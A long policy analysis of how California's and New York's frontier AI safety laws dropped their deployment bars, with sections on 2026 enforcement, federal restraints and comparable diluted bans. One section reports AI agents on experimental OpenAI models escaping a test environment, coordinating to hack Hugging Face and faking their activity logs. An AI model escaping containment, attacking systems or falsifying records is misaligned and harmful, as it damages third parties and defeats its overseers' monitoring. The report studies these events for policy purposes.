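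Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would pass agreed changes to it in the next session. The changes would make the law follow SB 53's approach, apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and lower the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. In exchange, the legislature kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and got a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

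The legislature carried out the deal in a March 2026 amendment that removed the bar on deployment. The bar had been on New York's statute book for about three months, and no court had the chance to define an unreasonable risk. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The clauses side by side

| Clause | SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | RAISE Act, 2025 bill | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
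|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment bar | Developer must "refrain" from release, and from training, if an unreasonable risk remains | Prohibits release and internal use | None | Prohibits release | None |
| Audit | Outside auditors "as appropriate" | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None | None; developer reviews its own safety protocol every year | None |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing agency, with a new board | None; the emergency services office receives reports | None; state offices receive reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
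| Liability for harm | Court may award damages to those harmed | Attorney general may recover damages, including punitive damages | Nothing added to existing law | Nothing added | Nothing added |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost, then 30% | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, only for harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
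| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who report violations | Adds contractors and an anonymous channel | Protects safety staff, with an anonymous channel at large developers | No separate protection | No separate protection |

New York's bar applied only when a company made a model available to others, whereas the bar in California's SB 1047 also applied to work inside the company. A developer that kept its best model for its own researchers would have violated California's bill, if the risk was unreasonable, but not New York's.

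### What a developer may do with a model it thinks is dangerous

An AI company with more than $500 million in revenue finishes training a frontier model. Its own tests indicate that the model can give an amateur expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The company concludes that this is a catastrophic risk as California's SB 53 defines it, a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. SB 53 allows the company to do the following:

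1. **Release the model to the public.** It must publish a report no later than the day of release, summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. No official has to agree.
2. **Change its own rules first.** A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it handles catastrophic risk, and must comply with it. If the framework rules out releasing such a model, the company can rewrite it. It then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the public may learn of the change after the model is out.
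3. **Use the model internally for as long as it likes.** It must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. The state keeps the summary confidential.
4. **Hold back details.** It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must generally describe what it has removed and why.

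The closest thing to a deployment bar in the final law is the rule that a company may not break its framework while the framework is in force. If a company promises not to release a model that helps amateurs build weapons, the state can penalise it for releasing one without first changing the promise. But the law sets no minimum for what the framework must promise. The company must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, and it sets those thresholds itself.

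The company may not mislead the public about the risk. If its tests had found the weapons problem, for example, it could not announce that they had found nothing of concern. It also may not retaliate against safety employees who tell the attorney general or federal authorities that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. This protection matters more without a deployment bar, because California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report a violation of the law, and releasing a dangerous model without hiding the danger is no longer a violation.

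A smaller company, with revenue of $500 million or less, does not need a framework or a published risk assessment even if it trains a model above the 10^26 threshold. Its report at release has to give little more than a contact method, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. The company could release the same model without mentioning weapons, provided it made no misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

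From January 2027, large developers will have the same freedom to release models in New York, but a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Other laws still apply in both states. In California, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted in 2024, people are liable for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Victims of a disaster could therefore sue the developer for negligence, and its own report would be strong evidence that it had known of the risk. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release before anyone was hurt.

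### Whether transparency should come first

The best argument for starting with disclosure is that neither courts nor officials yet know how to tell a reasonable risk from an unreasonable one. A judge hearing a case under SB 1047 would have had to predict what strangers might do with a model, using tests that experts do not fully trust. Cautious judges might block useful models, and the bar would have little effect if judges deferred to developers. Disclosure gives legislators information they can use to write a better standard later. In SB 53, the legislature found that additional legislation may be needed if smaller companies' models come to pose catastrophic risks.

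Transformer points out that published safety policies also create a public record, which judges and juries could use to decide what reasonable care means in AI development. SB 1047 would have required courts to compare a company's policy with those of other developers. Under SB 53, lawyers can still make that comparison if somebody sues, and a company that promises less than its competitors would have to explain why.

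Critics reply that developers were already publishing most of this. The legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, though their reporting was inconsistent. The law mainly makes these promises binding. However, each company decides how much to promise, and making promises binding gives it a reason to promise less. Without audits, the state will usually learn of a broken promise only if an employee speaks up. Transformer described enforcement as more "trust" than "verify", the reverse of the expert report's emphasis.

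The bar's defenders also thought it required very little. In 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called risk assessments, and a prohibition only in extreme cases, "the bare minimum" to expect from an industry that claims to act in the public's interest. The companies had already said they tested their models for these dangers. If that was true, the bar would rarely have forced a developer to give up a release.

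I find the critics' argument strongest where it takes the case for disclosure on its own terms.

The September 2025 amendments removed requirements that would have produced much of the evidence expected from disclosure. Audits would have shown whether companies followed their published plans. Reports of thefts and failed controls would have shown how often developers came close to a disaster, and public assessments of internal use would have covered the models that outsiders cannot test. The argument for gathering evidence before setting limits therefore supports the August 2025 bill better than the law Newsom signed.

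Some sceptics of regulation supported the result anyway. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer that mandatory disclosures about biological risk would not do much to make the average American trust AI companies, but that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". That is a reasonable view of a law that costs large developers little. It does not answer the question the deployment bar raised, of who may stop a company from releasing a model it knows is dangerous, and the final laws in California and New York give nobody that power.

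## What the frontier AI disclosure laws have changed so far

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. New York's amended RAISE Act does not take effect until 2027, so the evidence on these laws covers eleven months in one state. By early December 2026, nobody had announced a fine under SB 53, and no court was known to have found a breach of it. When OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company in July, state officials decided that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

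### What companies published

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the first major company to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its framework, published on 19 December 2025, covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over a model. Anthropic described the framework as building on practices it had followed for years under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document from 2023.

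SB 53 made the promises in a company's framework binding, but Anthropic kept its voluntary policy as a separate document, which may go further than the law requires. The state can directly enforce only the framework, so a company can put its most ambitious promises in a voluntary policy. The law's ban on false statements partly closes this gap, because a company that lied about following its voluntary policy could still be liable.

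The first public dispute over a framework came in February 2026, as Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model as high risk for cybersecurity, and the group said that OpenAI's framework required a model with that rating to have safeguards against deceiving its developers or escaping their control. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

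The attorney general has not announced any action over the accusation. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. A developer can therefore benefit from its own vague drafting, and the state would have to prove that the developer's reading is wrong.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without audits, enforcement will also depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), published by Stanford Law School, concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intent". This fairly describes the frameworks, but the reports developers must publish at release also cover test results.

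SB 53 requires a release report for a model, regardless of its capabilities, only if its training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations. Some important models may therefore not need one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded this threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

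SB 53 has had a clearer effect on other legislatures. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, credit it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that Illinois based its mid-2026 law on the California and New York laws and added requirements. But New York dropped the deployment bar when it followed SB 53.

### The attack that fell outside the reporting duty

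In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were running on experimental OpenAI models. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later.

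The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Most of SB 53's categories require a death or an injury, and an attack on a company's servers usually causes neither.

It is harder to say whether the attack falls under the category for deceptive models. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills rather than their honesty. But the deception must also materially increase the risk of catastrophe. Snow's conclusion is defensible if the attack showed no such increase, but an official who saw it as a sign of worse attacks to come could have reached the opposite conclusion.

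Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both California bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, because its list of incidents included a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested. But the incident also had to increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised the same objection. A larger difference is that SB 1047 required yearly outside audits, and an auditor might have noticed the weak test environment beforehand.

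OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation that did take place. It let METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, review 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded to the incident. They could explain what the agents did, but not whether managers had ignored warnings.

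OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law. Its August proposal would extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing and require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, but not an agent that damaged a system without exposing confidential data.

The number of incidents companies have reported under SB 53 is not public. According to CalMatters (2025), the reports are exempt from public records requests and go to legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions. The state's emergency office will begin publishing anonymised yearly totals in 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying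 with SB 53". Her doubt carries more weight than an outsider's would because legislators are among the few people entitled to see the reports.

Use of the whistleblower rules is equally hard to measure because the state's first summary of whistleblower reports is also due in 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Some AI company staff have voiced fears publicly, and more than 1,000 signed a letter calling for slower development. SB 53 protects reports of specific dangers, while the signatories objected to the direction of the whole industry, so the letter does not show that the official channel has failed.

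The attack did lead California to tighten its rules. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law creating a system to certify independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks (California Governor's Office, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). He also ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including for a "kill switch" to shut models down. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that this revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. As supporters of disclosure had hoped, evidence led to new rules within a year, but the evidence came from a voluntary announcement about an incident that the reporting duty had missed.

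### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes, both much older than the AI industry, but not SB 53. One is the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is a Civil Code section that lets public officials act to end a public nuisance, meaning a condition that harms or endangers the community at large.

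SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the unfair competition law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice. But Bonta has outlined a case based on allegations of misleading statements and inadequate safeguards, and he could have made both allegations without SB 53.

Both allegations resemble conduct that SB 53 regulates. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The older laws probably suited him better for two reasons:

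- **Threshold.** SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, and the harm to Hugging Face was far below its definition of a catastrophe. The general laws have no such minimum.
- **Remedies.** SB 53 provides for civil penalties. Bonta also wants an injunction and an abatement order, with which a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests models.

The suit therefore tests whether general law can be used to enforce public promises about safety, but it is a poor test of whether SB 53 itself gives a court something to enforce. SB 53 may make such suits easier, because every framework is a dated public statement that a prosecutor can compare with what the company did. Bonta did not need a framework for this case, however, because OpenAI had been making assurances for years before the law required any.

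Bonta's nuisance claim faces real difficulties, and no court has ruled on it. In 2017 a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted it for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend nuisance law to the marketing of opioid painkillers. Bonta can argue that OpenAI's case is closer to a traditional nuisance, since the company's own experiments reached other people's computers. OpenAI can reply that it has already fixed that failure, and a judge would then have to decide whether its current testing still endangers the public.

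The investigation has already produced information that SB 53 did not make public. In his complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but he does not say how serious those episodes were. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. A subpoena is still a stronger tool than SB 53's reporting rule, because the attorney general chooses the questions and can ask a judge to compel an answer.

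Other officials have also relied on powers outside the disclosure laws. Fifteen states jointly demanded an account of the attack from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta could also draw on a binding agreement that OpenAI signed when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summarising a Politico report. SB 53 lets a company write its own commitments, but OpenAI needed the state's approval to restructure and so had to make commitments the state would accept.

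### Federal restraints

The federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. But in 2026 it restrained AI companies more directly than any state did.

| Measure | Legal force | Who can stop a model | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Only the developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Pending | A judge, if the state wins | Court orders and penalties |
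| Federal export controls | Binding | The Commerce Department | Fines and criminal prosecution |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Only the developer | Criticism |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A bill | Congress, by passing it | None yet |

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may go to foreign buyers, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing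 system in practice.

If that is right, the federal system works like an approval requirement, which is stricter than anything in SB 53. The California law requires developers to publish their reasoning but does not let the state stop a release. Federal officials have stopped one without having to publish their reasons. They have not published a standard either, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that they would not disclose details. As a result, developers cannot tell in advance what would satisfy the government, and outsiders cannot judge whether it intervened for reasons of safety, trade or politics.

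The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is legally weaker because its commitments are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards are settled.

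In the accord, companies promise independent audits, a requirement that California's legislators removed from SB 53. A company could make that promise enforceable under SB 53 by writing it into its published framework, but is not required to.

The strictest federal proposal has not become law. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far more capable than people and any system with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) objects that the bill would cover systems already in use. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it. Casar has named a narrower ban,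 on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

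## What drove the dilution

Seven factors could explain the weakening in these cases. One actor may have had the power to block the text, or the people it would bind may have lobbied against it. New evidence may have shown that the risk was smaller. Legislators may have wanted the technology's benefits, or feared that the work would move elsewhere. The ban may have been too hard to define or enforce, or its sponsors may have settled for part of what they wanted. Several could apply to the same bill, but each would leave different evidence in the record.

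### A veto or a consensus rule

If one actor's power to block a text explains the weakening, the text should stay strong until it reaches that actor and then move towards what the actor wants. New York's RAISE Act followed this pattern. Legislators passed it in June 2025 with its ban on releasing dangerous models intact. A New York governor can ask for changes in return for signing a bill. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened a veto unless California's law replaced the text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Her proposal crossed out the entire original (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press (2026) that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach and that the sponsors could not persuade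 it otherwise.

Similarly, Massachusetts legislators lacked the votes to override a veto of the near-ban on police facial recognition, so Governor Charlie Baker could insist on changes. At the UN, every party to the Convention on Biological Diversity can block a decision. A news report republished by the Genetic Literacy Project concluded that a gene drive moratorium "was never likely to succeed" under that rule.

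Veto power explains the California cases less well. Legislators made most of the cuts to SB 53 before it reached Governor Gavin Newsom. They may have been trying to avoid a second veto, but nobody has published evidence of that. In 2019 no single person forced Phil Ting to shorten his ban on facial recognition in body cameras. He needed 21 votes in the state Senate and got 22. The gene drive moratorium also failed at IUCN, the conservation union, where no member has a veto.

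The power to block a text also does not explain why anyone would use it. Baker and Hochul had their own reasons for objecting, and other people were trying to give them more.

### Lobbying by the people a text would bind

Companies spend the most on lobbying when a bill threatens them, so heavy spending and a weakened bill could occur together even if the money changed nothing. A better test is whether the changes to the bill match what the lobbyists asked for.

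AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million to influence California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). In the third quarter of 2024, when legislators passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it, Google reported spending more than $10.7 million, mostly on advertising. CalMatters described this as the largest quarterly lobbying total in a decade. LAist reports that Google's filing covered more than 30 bills without a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much it spent against SB 1047. Google also gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September, after the legislators had voted.

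Anthropic's requests are easier to trace than Google's money. In July 2024 the company, which had not yet reported any lobbying expenses in California, offered to support SB 1047 if legislators changed it. Anthropic (2024) argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state should hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of prescribing how to prevent them. The table compares six of Anthropic's requests with the bill that passed that August and with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later.

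| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Met | Met |
| Have companies publish their safety plans, with redactions | Met | Met |
| Let companies decide what the plans contain | Not met | Largely met |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Not met | Met, except in emergencies |
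| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Not met | Met |
| Count a poor plan against a company after a catastrophe | Met | Not met |

SB 53 leaves out only the last of the six requests, which would have made it easier to hold a developer liable. The match does not prove Anthropic caused the changes, since other companies wanted many of the same ones. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills, said of the August 2024 amendments that "we've addressed core concerns from industry leaders" (Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024)). It is harder to find out who requested the 2025 cuts. The San Francisco Public Press asked for records of Wiener's contacts with industry, but state law exempts legislators' correspondence from disclosure.

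In New York, opponents of the RAISE Act had a fund of more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. The fund also campaigned against the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, in his run for Congress. Polls showed 84% support for the act, and 73 of the 79 letters legislators received were in favour, so public opinion cannot explain why the bill was weakened.

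Local lobbying does not fully explain Hochul's proposal, however, which went further than the industry group Tech:NYC had asked, according to sources in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. Supporters of the act also raised money for her, including nearly $250,000 at an October event that Bores co-hosted. Tech:NYC (2025) gave a policy argument for copying California, welcoming the deal because companies working in several states would have clearer expectations.

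Lobbying can also work without much money. In June 1977, 137 delegates to the Gordon Conference, the annual meeting where biologists had first raised the hazards of recombinant DNA, signed a letter to Congress opposing Senator Edward Kennedy's bill. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an opinion piece from that year, notes that the bill would have allowed fines on scientists of up to $10,000 a day for each violation. Legislators depended on these scientists to tell them how dangerous the work was.

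The body-camera ban helps test whether companies that sell the technology drove the dilution. Axon, a leading camera maker, had already said it would not add facial recognition for the foreseeable future, and Microsoft had refused to supply it to one Californian police agency for this purpose, according to the ACLU of San Diego & Imperial Counties. These companies therefore had little to lose from the ban, but police still fought the bill and Ting still had to shorten the ban.

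### Evidence that the risk was smaller

Evidence that a risk is small can explain why a rule was relaxed only if the evidence came first. With recombinant DNA, it did come before the safety guidelines were relaxed. In April 1977 Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had helped to shape the guidelines, sent the director of NIH a letter setting out evidence for relaxing them, and NIH began to do so in December 1978. But the Asilomar conference had already replaced the pause with conditional permission in 1975, when the organisers' risk estimates were still partly intuition.

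The best facial recognition algorithms of 2018 made one-twentieth as many errors as the best of five years earlier, according to federal tests cited by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2020). The committee's staff were analysing a bill meant to protect privacy while keeping the technology useful. Better accuracy reduces the risk of arresting the wrong person, but it also makes it easier to identify everyone at a protest. Hartzog (2023), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told a Senate subcommittee that accurate AI systems are "if anything, more dangerous" for this reason. Senators also cut Ting's ban from seven years to three, partly because the technology might improve, The Express Tribune reported.

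Nobody had field evidence for or against gene drives. Calestous Juma, a former head of the UN convention's secretariat, read the 2016 decision as governments saying they needed to know more, according to Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting*. That argument for caution would support a pause on releases at least as well as it supports case-by-case assessment.

For frontier AI, the dilution came before the evidence. Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do, but legislators cut audits and reports from SB 53 that would have supplied evidence. The most important new evidence, the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, led California to tighten its rules.

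### Promised benefits, and work moving elsewhere

Promised benefits should matter most when identifiable people stand to gain and someone with a vote represents them. Gene drives fit this description because they might help control malaria, which kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, most of them young African children, and several African governments wanted to keep the option of using them. By contrast, in 2000 the same convention, under the same consensus rule, had recommended against approving "terminator" seeds, which would mainly have benefited seed companies.

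Andrea Crisanti, who works on gene drives against malaria at Imperial College London, told Scientific American that a moratorium "would have been a disaster for developing the technology", and feared it would scare away funders. CAGJ's campaign briefing *The Case for a Global Moratorium on Genetically-engineered Gene Drives* listed a $75 million pledge from the Gates Foundation and $70 million from the Tata foundation. The campaigners wanted a moratorium on every use, including applied research, so governments that cared about malaria had reason to oppose the whole moratorium.

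The EU's AI Act made exceptions for promised benefits such as finding abducted children. Scientists fighting the 1977 bills on recombinant DNA could point to insulin. Reason also promised wheat that needs no fertiliser and, eventually, a cure for cancer.

The argument from benefits is weaker against the deployment bar in the AI bills. The bar covered only models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, so it would have kept a useful model from the public only if a court or an overcautious developer misjudged the risk. That could happen, but Newsom did not make this argument in his veto message. He objected more generally to "curtailing the very innovation" that he wanted to protect.

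The fear that work would move elsewhere also appears mainly in the AI debate. Newsom began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and OpenAI had warned Wiener that the bill could drive engineers out of the state. Wiener replied that moving would not exempt a developer, because the bill would cover any developer doing business in California. New York's experience also counts against this explanation, because its governor wanted the weaker text even though the state has far fewer frontier developers to lose.

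### Problems of definition

If drafting problems were the cause of the dilution, legislators could have fixed the definitions and kept the prohibition, as San Francisco did when it exempted phone locks from its facial recognition ban.

Critics of SB 1047 fairly objected to its central standard, "unreasonable risk", which a judge would have found difficult to apply to a new model. CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, called the bill's restrictions "unworkable". Some of the August 2024 amendments answered such complaints without weakening the standard. Calvin, whose organisation sponsored the bill, explains that anyone who spent less than $10 million retraining an existing model would have had no duties, which reassured developers who build on models that others publish.

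But legislators also removed rules that were easy to apply. The original RAISE Act required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, whether or not it had hurt anyone. Gounardes's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that his office wrote the clause to close a loophole in California's law. A company usually knows when it has discovered a theft and doesn't have to predict anything to report it. Legislators dropped the clause in negotiations with Hochul.

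Complaints about vagueness are also common when nobody has proposed a ban. A 2024 California bill required developers to publish a description of the data they used to train AI models. Opponents objected to its definitions and said it could expose trade secrets, and legislators reduced "a description" to "a high-level summary", as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) recounts.

### Sponsors who took part of what they wanted

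In several cases the sponsors agreed to the weaker text and explained why. Ting told CalMatters that he shortened his ban to satisfy senators. Gounardes said he was happy with the RAISE deal but did not consider the matter finished. Bores argued that New York had gone further than California and shown that its law was "merely a first step", according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Jim Thomas of the ETC Group, which had wanted a gene drive moratorium, said the UN's 2018 decision "gets pretty close" to one (Grens).

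A concession is worth making only if the person who asks for it can deliver something in return. Ting won the votes of the senators who wanted a shorter ban, and Bores and Gounardes won Hochul's signature. The companies that asked Wiener for changes in 2024 could not deliver Newsom's signature. Anthropic had promised its support only if legislators made every change it proposed, and Newsom vetoed the bill six weeks after the last large set of amendments. Senator Steven Bradford cut his proposed extension of the body-camera ban to three years and still fell two votes short.

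Sponsors can bargain for more when they have another way to pass a law. In 2018 a wealthy property developer paid for a ballot initiative on data privacy in California, and legislators hurried through their own act to prevent a public vote. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that the legislators relied partly on language from lobbyists, who softened the requirements. The resulting law was weaker than the developer's proposal, but without his initiative there would probably have been no law that year.

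This explanation accounts for why a weak rule passed instead of no rule. It depends on the other explanations, because sponsors settle only when they face opposition.

### San Francisco and other prohibitions that survived

These cases were chosen because the text was weakened, so they cannot show whether any of these causes is enough by itself. Proposals that survived also had opponents, and some had serious drafting problems.

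San Francisco's board of supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 1 on 14 May 2019 to forbid city departments, including the police, from obtaining or using facial recognition. The ban was part of a wider ordinance on surveillance technology and had no end date. Five days earlier, the California Assembly had passed Ting's ban, which was then permanent and covered only officers' cameras. By September, Ting had limited his ban to three years. The city's ban was broader, and only the exemption for phones weakened it.

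Several things differed:

- **Who had to comply.** San Francisco's ban bound one city's employees, and its police said they had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017. Ting's bill bound every police force in the state, including those in San Diego County, where officers had made tens of thousands of scans. Tenth Amendment Center, an advocacy group that supports state power, describes heavy opposition from police around California.
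- **Who could block it.** Eight votes on the 11-member board were enough to override a veto by the mayor, and the ban did not need the governor's signature.
- **Who would lose business.** The ban left private companies free to use the technology, and one city was a small part of the market.

Oakland also banned city use that year, and Bellingham's voters passed their police ban directly in 2021, so its supporters did not have to persuade legislators or a governor. The UN recommendation against terminator seeds shows that even a consensus rule can have nearly the same effect as a ban when nobody is ready to sell the product.

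These comparisons suggest that a ban survives most easily where few people already depend on the technology it forbids. Selection explains part of this pattern, because cities whose police rely on facial recognition are less likely to propose a ban. An early ban may also be easy to pass because it changes little at the time. Some demand for the technology existed even in San Francisco, where police later asked other agencies to run searches for them.

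The table rates each explanation. "Strong" means the timing, the text or the statements of those involved support it, and "weak" means the record contains little support for it or tends to contradict it.

| Explanation | Recombinant DNA | Facial recognition, US states | Facial recognition, EU | Gene drives | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One actor could block the text | Weak; no one person ended the pause | Strong in Massachusetts, weak in California | Partial; governments and Parliament both had to agree | Strong at the UN, weak at IUCN | Strong in New York, partial in California |
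| Lobbying | Strong against the bills in Congress | Strong; mainly police, with vendors in Washington | Partial; stakeholders opposed the 2020 pause | Partial; researchers campaigned openly | Strong |
| Evidence of a smaller risk | Strong after 1976, weak before | Partial; accuracy improved | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Promised benefits | Partial | Partial | Strong; they shaped the exceptions | Strong | Partial |
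| Work moving elsewhere | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Partial in California |
| Hard to define or enforce | Partial; scientists could only estimate risks | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial |
| Sponsors settled | Weak; scientists wrote the terms themselves | Strong | Strong; Parliament traded its ban for other concessions | Partial | Strong |

### Procedure as a political bargain

In 1987 Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that legislators use administrative procedures to control agencies they cannot watch closely, according to *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, a set of student notes on Wikisum. A law can decide who receives notice of a plan, who may comment and who must prove what. In what the three called "stacking the deck", these choices favour the groups whose support passed the law, long after the legislators have moved on.

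On their theory, the details of a surviving rule matter more than its label. Washington's House bill and final law on facial recognition were both procedural, but only the House bill would have let elected councils stop police from using the technology. SB 53 gives developers a similar advantage, because each company writes the framework that the state then uses to judge it.

*Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, a study of public comments on a reform of Medicare's fees for doctors, casts some doubt on the theory. The agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to the doctors the reform was meant to help. A procedure can therefore favour a group that its designers did not have in mind, especially if that group has more reason to take part.

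Terry Moe took a gloomier view in a 1989 chapter, writing that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective" (quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*). In his account, opponents who cannot defeat a new agency help design it and ask for limits that will weaken it. Supporters also restrict it, because they fear that their opponents will one day control it. SB 1047's planned regulator attracted both kinds of objection. Calvin attributes its removal to stakeholders who worried about excessive overhead, and Anthropic warned that the regulator might do harm "depending on its opinions or political agenda". Anthropic's worry had some basis, since an agency with broad powers and few experts can make bad rules. But without the regulator, the state had no specialist body to judge whether the companies' plans were any good.

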